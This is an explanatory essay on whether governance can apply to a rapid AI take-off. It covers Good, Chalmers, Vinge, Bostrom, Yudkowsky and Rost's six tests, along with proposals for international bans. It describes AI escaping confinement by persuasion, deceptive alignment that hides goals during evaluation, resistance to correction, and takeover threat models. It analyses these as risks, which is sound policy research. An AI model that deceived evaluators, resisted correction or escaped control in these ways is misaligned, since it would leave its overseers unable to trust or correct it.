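# Can governance apply to a rapid AI take-off beyond human level?

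## What take-off, intelligence explosion and governance mean

An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of AI progress that occurs when AI systems help to build better AI systems, which help to build still better ones. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. Advances that would have taken years then take months or less. Human-level AI can do about the full range of intellectual work that people can do, while superintelligence far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual domain. The take-off is the transition from human level to superintelligence, which recursive self-improvement would bring about if it went far enough.

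Governance is the set of rules, institutions and agreements through which people decide how to build and use AI, and enforce those decisions. Examples include statutes, treaties and company rules about which models may run without supervision. A take-off makes two parts of this definition harder to satisfy. First, people have to make the decisions. If a superintelligence ran the world on its own judgement, people would no longer be governing AI, even if it ran the world well. Second, the decisions have to be enforced. If nobody can check compliance with a limit on the pace of AI development, the limit restrains only developers who were willing to slow down anyway.

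The matter became practical in 2026 because AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, and those companies aim to automate the rest of AI research too (Chan, Winter and colleagues, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 2026). Improving AI through software alone requires no new chip factory, so each improved system can start developing the next almost at once.

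### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes in the Second World War, gave the idea its name. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, and reasoned from there:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
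2. An ultraintelligent machine is better than any human at every intellectual activity, so it is better than any human at designing machines.
3. It can therefore design a better machine than humans can. If humans designed the first one, the new machine is better than its designer.
4. The new machine is a better designer again, and the step repeats.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that Good left implicit the repetition of machines designing better machines. Good's argument depends mostly on this repetition, because one improved successor would just be a better product. Ord also uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly enough to include loops where people still do nearly all the work and loops whose gains soon fizzle out, so the loop can exist without an explosion.

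In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the filmmaker James Barrat quotes Good's guess that anyone who could build a machine of ordinary human attainments could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the money. An earlier essay, Good (1962), sketched the route in four steps: build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, spend more until it reaches the level of a baby Newton, teach it how it is built, then ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. The argument concerns what such a machine could design, and the four steps don't specify how long each round would take.

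In his best-known passage, Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote the passage usually leave out this condition. It is prudent but odd, because it assumes that the people in charge will not know how to control the machine and will have to ask it. Good's paper opened with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine soon. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat obtained from Good's former assistant, Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", and thought that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

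### Chalmers's version and its defeaters

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument so that a critic has to say which premise fails. It uses three grades of system. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The premises are then:

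1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++, though every line of the argument is qualified by "absent defeaters". The time limits are loose, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades. Chalmers thought "within years" a reasonable guess for the last step, but someone can accept the whole argument without expecting a sudden leap.

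The idea of an extendible method, one that its users can easily improve to get more intelligent systems, supports the second premise. Programs and learning algorithms are extendible in this sense, but biological reproduction is not. Copying a human brain into a computer is not extendible on its own either, because past a certain point a more faithful copy is no more intelligent than the original.

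The third premise restates Good's argument as a mathematical induction. One system counts as significantly more intelligent than another if the difference is at least as large as the one between the first AI+ and its maker. If every system can make a successor significantly more intelligent than itself, enough generations will lead to superintelligence. The argument assumes that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. If the thesis is false, a 10% gain might lead to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Even an endless series of such gains would compound to only about 21%. The resulting system would be more intelligent than people, but by much less than a person is more intelligent than a mouse.

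Chalmers regards diminishing returns of this kind as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but leans towards thinking the thesis holds. He gives the example that Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person, yet could design a computer when the average person would design nothing important. One exceptional person is weak evidence for a claim about every later generation of machines. Measurements of AI research itself are much more direct evidence, but none existed in 2010.

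An intelligence explosion might also improve some abilities and not others. A system could keep getting better at programming without getting better at solving social problems, waging war or making peace, and Chalmers treats the strength of the correlations between these abilities as an open question. This matters for governance because institutions could cope more easily with an explosion in theorem-proving than with one in persuasion or cyberattack.

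Defeaters are whatever keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create more intelligent ones. Chalmers lists disasters, disinclination, active prevention and shortages of resources such as energy. Governance enters the argument as active prevention, which Chalmers says could use legal, financial or military means. He thinks motives, meaning people or machines that do not want the next step or want to stop it, are most likely to block an explosion. But he finds it far from obvious that prevention could hold indefinitely. His argument assumes that nobody has successfully prevented the outcome, so it does not show that governance must fail.

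Someone who expects an intelligence explosion can reply that it requires only one AI+ that greatly values creating still greater systems. Chalmers grants that this may be right if that system comes first, but earlier systems may be able to restrain it.

### Speed, and the two senses of "singularity"

In an intelligence explosion each generation is cleverer than the last. Chalmers distinguishes this from a speed explosion, in which each generation thinks faster. Suppose AI designers need two years of their own working time to double the speed of computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers now run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and the total is

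2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

After ten doublings, less than two days before the four-year mark, the designers think 1,024 times as fast as they did at the start. If each generation is also 10% more intelligent, ten generations multiply intelligence by only about 2.6. A speed explosion and an intelligence explosion can each happen without the other. Officials would have no time to react to a mind of ordinary intelligence running a thousand times faster than a human, though they could follow its reasoning afterwards. If a far more intelligent mind ran at human speed, they would have plenty of time but might not be able to judge what it was doing.

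In theory, infinitely many doublings fit inside those four years. This is a mathematical singularity, in which a quantity passes every finite level before a fixed date. Physics rules out the literal version, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects it. Modellers who use such curves mean that the curves could fit a large part of the rise before some limit slows it. Futurists use the word for a point past which nobody can foresee human affairs, the sense that the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave it in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Neither sense implies the other. Steady exponential growth never reaches a mathematical singularity, yet it could still lead to a future that nobody can foresee. Chalmers uses "singularity" in a third sense, for Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not anything goes to infinity.

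The usual terms for how long a take-off lasts come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). As the research group AI Impacts summarises them, a slow take-off lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom argued that a slow take-off leaves time to try one policy after another, train experts and negotiate treaties. In a moderate one, governments can use their existing institutions but can hardly build new ones. A fast one leaves almost no time to deliberate, so the outcome depends on what people put in place beforehand. These durations are measured from the point when AI reaches human level, so someone may think human-level AI is a century away and still expect a fast take-off.

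Not everyone uses these terms as Bostrom does. AI Impacts also records a definition by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, under which a take-off is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, and a transition that is "slow" in this sense could be moderate in Bostrom's. Two people who both expect a slow take-off may therefore disagree by decades about how long governments have.

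### Before, during and after

Whether governance can apply depends on which period one has in mind: the approach to human level, the take-off itself, or the world afterwards.

During the approach to take-off, existing institutions deal with companies that people still run. Chan and colleagues propose that governments require standard reports on how far AI has automated AI research, and consider having outsiders evaluate systems before companies use them internally. For the take-off itself, they suggest limits on how fast capabilities may rise, and ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres. Ord also lists, as possible restrictions, compulsory pauses at set levels of capability and bans on certain kinds of recursive self-improvement. After the take-off, the task is to preserve the checks that states, companies and branches of government place on one another. For this, Chan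 and colleagues suggest requiring AI systems in government to follow the law, and giving citizens their own AI to detect and contest abuses.

Someone can deny one of these and accept another. A person who thinks no institution could restrain a superintelligence may want to ban building one for that reason. Another may expect competition to defeat any ban but still expect courts and legislatures to cope afterwards if take-off is slow. Someone could even coherently hold that people could decide nothing during a take-off of a few days and yet shape its result, because, as Chalmers observes, the values of early systems may constrain the values of the systems they go on to build. When someone says only that nobody can govern AI beyond human level, it is therefore unclear which of these they are denying.

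People may also have to write a rule before the period in which it applies. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* discusses which preparations people can put off. Chan and colleagues argue that progress during a take-off would outpace normal policymaking, so governments have to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. On that view, most of the governance of a take-off happens before it begins.

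The boundaries are blurry in practice. Companies use their newest systems internally first, so a take-off could begin without any outsider knowing. Chan and colleagues therefore want indicators that would detect its onset. Systems could also become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before they surpass humans generally. This might give society longer to respond, but society would also face some of the dangers earlier.

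### Three reasons for doubt

The simplest reason to doubt governance is speed. Legislatures, courts and treaty conferences move only as fast as people can read, argue and vote. Faster decisions would only partly help, because carrying them out takes time in the physical world. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. The difficulty varies by domain. In cybersecurity, they note, attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI and keep pace with each other.

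Another doubt is that once the capability gap, the difference in ability between a system and its overseers, is wide enough, the overseers may be unable to tell whether the system's work is sound or its explanations honest. Good's condition about the docile machine already reflects this worry. Chan and colleagues add that as people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice faults and lose the expertise to fix them. They also say that nobody has yet found a reliable way to use AI systems as overseers instead.

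Competition is the reason that changed Good's mind. People might have the time and understanding to stop, but carry on because they expect a rival to do so. Chalmers recounts discussing the matter with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, who agreed that the US government would not try to prevent AI beyond human level, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. That conversation tells us little about what a government would do, but the reasoning applies to companies as well as states. Competition can also lead to attempts at prevention. Chan and colleagues warn that a state that expects a rival to gain a decisive military lead might threaten or take action to prevent it.

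These doubts call for different remedies, and resolving one can leave the others in place. A take-off spread over fifty years would give parliaments ample time but still end with systems as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. A single developer with no rivals could stop at any time, but it would have to recognise that it needed to. An effective international agreement would end the race and allow more time by slowing progress, but whoever eventually built a superintelligence under its terms would still have to oversee something more capable than themselves.

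## The case that governance stops working beyond human level

Speed, the capability gap and competition together suggest that people can govern AI only up to roughly human level, which is a stronger claim than any of the three supports alone. Vernor Vinge made most of this case in 1993. Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed the argument about speed. In 2026 Tony Rost, who directs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, added an explanation of why institutions need overseers who can understand what they oversee.

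### Vinge on foresight, bans and confinement

In an essay for a NASA symposium, Vinge expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He used a comparison with evolution to argue that foresight would then fail. Animals adapt to new problems, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests every change in the real world. People can run experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines that ran such simulations faster still would create a world as different from human history as human history is from the lives of animals. He thought people would have to discard their models of politics and economies, because those models come from a world in which humans are the most intelligent agents. He could offer only the rise of humankind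 as an analogy for what might happen a month or two, or even a day or two, after such a machine appeared.

Governance can still work when foresight fails. Governments rarely predict financial crises or epidemics, but they cope by watching what happens and changing the rules. Vinge therefore also had to rule out the other ways people might stay in charge: forbidding the machines, locking them up or building obedience into them.

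Vinge thought a ban would not stop progress, even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, he argued, so forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". This is a good argument against one country giving up superintelligence alone. It is weaker against a ban that every major power joins, because someone would have to break it without the others noticing or responding, and Vinge did not discuss how hard that would be.

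Vinge's argument about confinement was a reply to Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology who thought people could use superhuman machines safely behind physical barriers or built-in rules. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Two years of the prisoner's thinking would take about one minute of the masters' time, and sooner or later the prisoner would think of "helpful advice" that also happened to set the prisoner free. This prisoner's only advantage is speed, which Vinge calls weak superhumanity. Strong superhumanity would be a better kind of mind. Vinge thought the difference was profound, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight.

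Vinge thought that built-in rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competitors would choose the dangerous version. His argument against bans also depends on competition. If governments managed to end the race, only his argument about confinement would remain.

Vinge thought people could still have some influence. He compared them to someone starting an avalanche, who cannot stop it but can choose some of the initial conditions, even if nobody knows which nudge is the right one. He had hoped that improving human intelligence with computers and networks would be safer than building separate machines. By the end of the essay he was not sure, partly because a reviewer had pointed out that the improved people could become a sinister elite.

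### Too fast to learn from mistakes

Governments usually learn to control a technology by trial and error. Aviation authorities let aircraft fly, investigate the crashes and change the rules. If an AI take-off is fast enough, governments may not have time to change the rules after the first failure.

Bostrom's reason for taking a fast take-off seriously fits in one formula, which Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, gives in a summary of his book:

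rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first the effort comes mainly from human developers. Past what Bostrom calls the crossover point, it comes mainly from the system itself, so each improvement adds to the effort behind the next. If recalcitrance does not rise as quickly as this effort, progress accelerates, and experience from before the crossover would be a poor guide to how much time remains.

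Yudkowsky expected capability to jump over weeks or hours, not years. He defended this forecast at length in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, which they later published as a book. He made his fuller argument about mistakes in 2022, in *AGI Ruin*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. His example comes from neural networks. For decades, most networks used a function called the sigmoid to set how strongly each artificial neuron responds. A simpler function, the ReLU, works much better, but researchers took decades to discover, test and widely adopt it. Methods for controlling a superintelligence might be just as simple in hindsight. Yudkowsky worries that people will have to rely on the equivalent of sigmoids on the "first critical try", when a failure could kill everyone who might have learned from it.

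Yudkowsky thinks people might solve every difficulty on his list if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. His argument is therefore about time and the consequences of failure, and it would be much less persuasive if people could practise safely on weaker systems. He doubts that such practice would be enough. An hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical in Chicago, it was almost critical but had not produced much power. He likewise expects any superintelligence to have predecessors that look like obvious warnings afterwards but that did not do what the final system does.

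A gradual take-off would at least leave room for such practice. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that researchers could test systems slightly below human level and would not have to get everything right in advance. Machines could still outpace the people checking them. Sandberg (2018) lists oversight that is slower than the systems it covers among the risks of faster computing, along with early decisions that close off later options. He adds that physical machinery is slow and may be hard to speed up. People would therefore have more time to react to a change that needs new factories than to one that needs only new software.

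The speed of a take-off can also be a reason to build faster institutions. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) recommend arrangements that could change constitutions quickly and impose global rules much faster than countries usually negotiate and ratify treaties. These arrangements could help in a take-off lasting months, but would hardly help in one lasting hours.

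The same paper describes a danger that faster institutions would not remove, a "super-persuader" that could talk almost any person or group into almost any position unless they had similarly powerful AI to help them. Signing an agreement would then no longer show that someone had freely accepted it, so Bostrom and colleagues suggest treating consent as valid only if the person had a qualified AI adviser.

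### Rost's six tests

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that theories of governance have always assumed "cognitive comparability", meaning that those who govern and those they govern have roughly equal mental ability. John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only if citizens can assess the reasons for using it. Philip Pettit defined freedom as not being subject to anyone's uncontrolled power to interfere in your life, so citizens must be able to recognise and contest arbitrary interference. Joseph Raz allowed people to follow an authority whose reasoning they do not understand, but only if they can judge its track record. Each theory requires citizens to understand something about their rulers, and none had to cover the case where they cannot.

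The paper analyses a superintelligence that governs people. It does not analyse whether people could govern a superintelligence, although readers could easily take it as proof that they would fail.

Rost draws six tests from political theory and AI safety research:

- **Legitimacy:** does the institution have a right to rule, beyond being good at it?
- **Accountability:** can others see what it does, make it justify its decisions and impose consequences?
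- **Corrigibility:** can people correct it or shut it down?
- **Non-domination:** can the governed contest its decisions effectively enough that it has no uncontrolled power over them?
- **Subsidiarity:** does it act only where lower levels of government cannot, and stay within those limits?
- **Resilience:** can the rest of the system carry on if it fails?

Rost treats every test as necessary, so a proposal that fails one is inadequate. Rost first applies the tests to real institutions, which do not pass them all perfectly either.

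The example for legitimacy is COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use it in sentencing even though the developer kept its method a trade secret. The court required warnings about the program's limitations and barred judges from letting its score decide the sentence. Later research found that COMPAS predicted no better than untrained volunteers who had very little information. Using the program only for advice was workable because judges could still think a case through for themselves.

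Central banks know more about monetary policy than the legislators who oversee them, but they are still accountable because they publish minutes, testify in public and depend on politicians for appointments. Legislators with staff economists can see whether inflation is on target and whether the bank's explanations make sense. Even a secretive bank has to testify, and politicians can replace its leaders.

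The Roman dictator is the example for corrigibility. In an emergency, the Senate could appoint a dictator with full authority for up to six months to preserve the constitution, not change it. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, resolved a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned at once. A dictator had the means to refuse to step down, but Rost thinks the arrangement worked because his advantage in ability was limited, other Romans expected him to resign, and he would have faced consequences if he had not. Where such conditions weaken, emergency powers tend to grow and last.

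Rost uses the European Commission as an example when discussing non-domination. The Commission is unelected but regulates hundreds of millions of people. National experts, the European Parliament, the courts and member states' governments can all challenge it. Critics still think citizens have too little political influence over it, so Rost finds some domination even where the checks are fairly strong.

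The example for subsidiarity also comes from the EU. National parliaments can object that a proposed law belongs at a lower level, and if they cast a third of the available votes within eight weeks, the Commission must review it. In 2012, twelve parliaments reached that threshold for the first time, over a proposal on the right to collective action. The Commission withdrew the proposal but gave a different reason, a lack of support among member governments. For resilience, Rost uses the 2008 financial crisis, when failures of supervision made one another worse. The reforms that followed added layers of oversight but gave the new Financial Stability Board no power to enforce its decisions.

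Rost chose these short illustrations, so they are not an independent test of the theory. They do support the plausibility of its central observation that each check works, as far as it does, because somebody other than the institution can judge what the institution is doing.

### What fails under a superintelligence

Rost then imagines a superintelligence with a limited job in government, such as checking compliance with a treaty. A constitution restricts it to that field, and national and local governments keep all their other powers. People can suspend, replace or dissolve it, and they must regularly vote to renew it. Rost also assumes that the system at least tries to do its job. These conditions are generous, since a hostile system would fail the tests for much simpler reasons.

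| Test | What goes wrong | Rost's classification |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens cannot follow the reasons for decisions | Structural; needs new theory |
| Accountability | Overseers cannot judge its explanations or performance | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | It has to accept limits that it could overcome | Depends on technical progress, though Rost calls this contested |
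| Non-domination | It has the power to interfere at will, even if it never does | Structural; needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Its success keeps justifying a wider role | Structural; better design may help |
| Resilience | One system becomes a single point of failure | Structural; better design may help |

Four of the six tests fail structurally, meaning that the failure appears in every version of the arrangement and gets worse as the capability gap widens. For two of them, Rost suggests familiar remedies: several systems that check one another would avoid a single point of failure, and independent reviewers could enforce the limits of the mandate. Those limits would still come under constant pressure. Legislatures might vote to give a successful system more work, the system might exceed its powers in a crisis and win approval afterwards, and nobody can draw exact boundaries between fields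 in complicated matters.

The failures of legitimacy and non-domination are harder to repair. People dominated by an ordinary institution can restructure it or replace its officials, but no reform of the institution can remove domination that comes from the difference in ability itself.

It is also hard to explain why a superintelligence would be corrigible. It might accept correction because it values doing so, but then somebody has already solved the problem of giving it the right values. Barriers might contain it however clever it is, but nobody has demonstrated any that would. It might be too weak to resist, but then it is not the system Rost set out to examine. Rost also leaves open the possibility that a superintelligence might reason its way to accepting correction because it saw the value of keeping people's trust.

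The verdict on legitimacy depends on the difference between opacity and incomprehensibility. A system is opaque if people cannot see how it reasons. COMPAS was opaque because its workings were a trade secret, and language models are opaque because researchers cannot fully trace what happens inside them. Disclosure could solve the first problem, and better tools could solve the second. A system is incomprehensible if people could see every step and still not follow it. A judge's 200-page opinion may be hard to read, but a diligent reader can follow it because reader and judge have the same kind of mind. Rost expects a superintelligence to be incomprehensible, since it would lose its advantage if it were limited to reasoning people could follow.

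That inference is too quick, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. If a superintelligence designed a vaccine by reasoning that nobody understood, people could still test the vaccine in a trial. Rost considers a similar approach under Raz's theory, where citizens judge results instead of reasons, and calls it the most promising route to legitimacy. The objection is that a superintelligence might change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it. It could also influence the measures people used to judge it, and people might need its abilities to know whether those measures still captured what they cared about. This problem is serious for a system that manages an economy, but much smaller for a vaccine trial. Rost accepts that if the problem turns out to be opacity after all, the failure of legitimacy is a technical problem that people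 might solve.

### Why the checks fail together

In ordinary institutions, when one check is weak, the others can still work. Rost argues that a large capability gap between AI and humans removes this protection. Citizens must understand an AI system's reasons for it to be legitimate, overseers must evaluate its performance to hold it accountable, and people must recognise bad decisions to contest them. All three checks fail at once if nobody can judge the system independently.

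Suppose, for illustration, that each of three checks misses a serious abuse one time in ten. All three would miss it one time in a thousand if they failed independently, but one time in ten if they relied on the same overseers and failed whenever those overseers didn't understand the system. A government would gain almost nothing by adding more committees that depended on the same overseers' understanding.

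This argument does not fully match Rost's own classification. Accountability is one of the checks that fail together, but Rost lists it as dependent on technical progress rather than structural, while admitting that this label may understate the problem. The count of four failures therefore matters less than the explanation of why they are connected.

### Is the result built in?

Rost considers the objection that the argument is circular. The six tests come largely from democratic and republican theory, in which rulers should give reasons that citizens can understand. A superintelligence, by definition, thinks beyond the level of citizens, so it seems bound to fail the tests, and we would learn from its failure only what was already assumed in them.

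Rost gives two replies. The first is that rigged tests would have failed every existing institution, whereas these give varied results. Central banks largely pass on accountability, while sentencing software partly fails on legitimacy. The second is that the dependence on comparable minds is itself the discovery. Political theorists had never needed to state this assumption because it had always been true. Separating the failures also shows which ones better design or technology might repair.

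The second reply is better. Tests can distinguish between human institutions and still be impossible for any superintelligence to pass. The replies also leave a circularity unresolved. Rost calls a capability gap "radical" when overseers can no longer judge a system well enough for the usual checks to work, so the checks break down under a radical gap by definition. Whether a particular superintelligence would be past that point, and in which fields, is a factual question that political theory cannot answer.

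### When people are the governors

Rost discusses the opposite arrangement in one sentence, predicting that checks will fail together wherever the gap between a governed system and its overseers grows faster than tools for interpreting the system can close it. Rost does not make the rest of this comparison, which is inferred from Rost's framework.

Accountability carries over almost unchanged. A regulator has to see what an AI system does, judge its explanations and be able to impose consequences. Corrigibility carries over completely and becomes more important, because people who cannot correct a system are not governing it, even if they have legal authority over it. People also could not assume, as Rost generously does, that the system was trying to do what they asked.

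The legitimacy objection mostly does not apply when a parliament makes laws about AI, because people are giving reasons to other people, who can follow them, and a superintelligence could easily understand the rules. The objection returns only if ministers base their decisions on AI advice that they cannot explain to the public. The non-domination objection applies only if a machine's owners cannot reliably correct it. Pettit's test is about who has the power to interfere, so a machine that is legally a tool could still dominate its owners if it could escape their control.

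The pressure towards a wider mandate also applies to AI, since companies and ministries could hand it their work one task at a time, with a good reason each time. But AI need not be a single point of failure, because people can use many different systems.

The argument is weaker when applied to humans governing a superintelligence. The failures that Rost thinks need new political theory mainly concern whether a superintelligence could have the right to rule. Human government of a superintelligence would depend mostly on accountability and corrigibility, where Rost thinks technical progress might help. But the warning about shared dependence still fully applies. An inspector, a court and a legislature would give little protection if they all relied on the same experts and those experts no longer understood the system.

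### The claim in premises

With these pieces in place, the claim that governance works only up to human level can be set out as follows:

1. To govern an AI system, people must be able to tell whether it keeps to their rules and correct it if it does not.
2. People cannot do this with a system whose abilities far exceed their own.
3. They also cannot do it during a take-off, because events would move too fast.
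4. Nothing that people set up in advance could do the checking and correcting for them.
5. So people cannot govern AI during a take-off or after it.
6. Competition will take AI beyond human level whatever people decide.
7. So people will lose the ability to govern AI.

The premise about ability is too broad, because some rules concern things that people can observe directly. For example, inspectors can measure how much electricity a data centre uses without understanding a superintelligence. For such rules, the premise holds only if the system can deceive the inspectors or stop them from acting on what they find.

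*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Bostrom's book, collected several early doubts about the premise of speed. Hanson thought that intelligence consists of many separate skills, so no single project could improve all of them much faster than the rest of the world. Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology reliably speeds up its progress. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, suspected that exponentially growing complexity might one day stop progress for both machines and people. All three were writing before AI systems could do serious research, so their doubts are more useful for identifying assumptions to test than for estimating how fast a take-off would be now.

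The claim depends heavily on the premise about preparation, although its short version leaves that premise out. Even if people lost all ability to supervise a superintelligence directly, they could already have built it to keep to their rules, or built other systems to watch it. Vinge's objections to confinement and built-in rules support the premise, but they do not cover AI overseers, and his objection to built-in rules assumes a race.

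### Three conclusions from one claim

Someone who accepts the argument through step 5 can still reject its claim about competition and conclude that people should act before the take-off. Bostrom took this position when he published *Superintelligence*. In Noema's *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, he said that a sane and well-coordinated humanity would postpone superintelligence until it knew how to build it safely. Proposals for an international ban take the same approach. People can also reach this conclusion by doubting the premise about preparation. Forethought accepts that by default there will be no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error, so it wants countries to improve slow institutions and agree on how to share power before an intelligence explosion begins.

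Acting beforehand is compatible with moving quickly. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Counting only the interests of people who already exist, he finds that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting, because those people will otherwise die of something else. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best course is to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before full deployment. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth" in the abstract, which Marginal Revolution reprints in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). That advice makes sense only if people can still enforce a pause after AI reaches human level.

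Another possible conclusion is to give up. This requires every premise in the list, plus the premise that nothing people do beforehand affects what happens afterwards. That is a much stronger claim than that people will lose control. Vinge came closer to fatalism than the others, but he rejected this extra premise in his avalanche comparison.

Someone who agrees that people are too slow and not clever enough might conclude that only other AI systems could do the checking, or even make the decisions. Rost's analysis applies directly to letting AI make the decisions, because that AI would be governing people. Rost suggests that any workable proposal would need several systems that check one another, and would have to confine them to fields in which people can judge the results. People would have to choose those fields while they could still understand what they were giving away, because after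 that a super-persuader could talk them into handing over the rest.

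## The case for forbidding superintelligence in advance

Even if people could not govern AI once a take-off had begun, they could still decide whether to let one begin. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make this case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky had sounded closer to giving up on 1 April 2022, when he announced, ostensibly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). He thought humanity was obviously not going to solve the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In the book, he and Soares are no more hopeful about alignment, but they think governments could still stop everyone from building a superintelligence.

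### Why there might be only one attempt

Yudkowsky and Soares think losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). They expect human extinction to follow if developers use anything like current techniques.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also from MIRI, explains what is wrong with those techniques. Developers create a model by running an automated process that adjusts billions or trillions of numbers until the model performs well, not by writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can tell from those numbers how the model will act in an unfamiliar situation, or change them by hand to give it a chosen goal. Developers have to find faults by watching the model and then retrain it, which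 works only as long as a faulty model cannot stop them.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* described Yudkowsky's "first critical try" as a gap between "Before" and "After" the point where failure becomes fatal, and added that gradual progress does not remove that gap. Even if capability rises by only 1% a week, there will be a first week in which a system could take over if it tried. Developers will by then have tested their safety methods only on systems that could not.

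This shows that people would have to extrapolate, but not how far. If the first dangerous system differs only slightly from the last harmless one, most of what researchers have learned should still hold. The exception is a system that behaves well only because it is too weak to gain anything by misbehaving. Rost cites research on this possibility, called deceptive alignment, where a model seems aligned during evaluation but pursues other goals once deployed. Good test results would then be weak evidence of safety, even if the two systems were nearly the same. The claim that there is only one attempt therefore depends heavily on how likely such deception is and whether researchers could detect it.

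Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) titled their critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The book includes a science-fiction story about how disaster might happen, but Yudkowsky and Soares present it only as an example, as Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* notes. The charge of unfalsifiability has some force against the wider argument. Scher and colleagues treat lying and cheating by current models as evidence that developers will fail at the harder task, yet on the view that developers get only one attempt, good behaviour by the same models would prove little. This asymmetry can be reasonable, just as crashing in a simulator is enough to disqualify a trainee pilot from flying, even though landing safely in it wouldn't show that the pilot was ready for a storm.

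### Why partial measures might not be enough

Scher and colleagues concede that bans are not usually the best way to handle a dangerous technology, but they make an exception for superintelligence because they think less burdensome policies would leave somebody free to build it. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

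Advocates of a ban reject licensing because regulators, like AI developers, do not know how to align a superintelligence. They also doubt that people could rely on better defences. Software companies might eventually secure every critical system against AI hackers, but attackers would probably have capable AI before then.

Partial measures could still help, despite these arguments. Two extra years would be very valuable if researchers needed only two years to solve alignment. Scher and colleagues grant that even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want a longer halt because they think alignment is probably difficult and might take decades.

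Scher and colleagues also oppose waiting for clearer signs of danger. Nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous ability, so governments that waited might act only after it had appeared. Once an AI system can do much of AI research, inspectors have to check what people use existing models for, as well as whether anyone is training new ones. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter. That assumption is much weaker now that AI writes most of the code at the leading companies. A treaty signed at the end of 2026 would probably need more intrusive inspections than they had planned.

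### The statement on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, launched a public campaign for a prohibition in October 2025 with its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". They want it to stay in force until scientists broadly agree that developers can build such a system safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. In its press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute welcomed AI tools that help to solve pressing problems.

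The latest count appears to be 134,015 signatures, from the Future of Life Institute's undated list of open letters. The statement's own website has shown 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The website's total is probably older, since Rost reported more than 133,000 in 2026.

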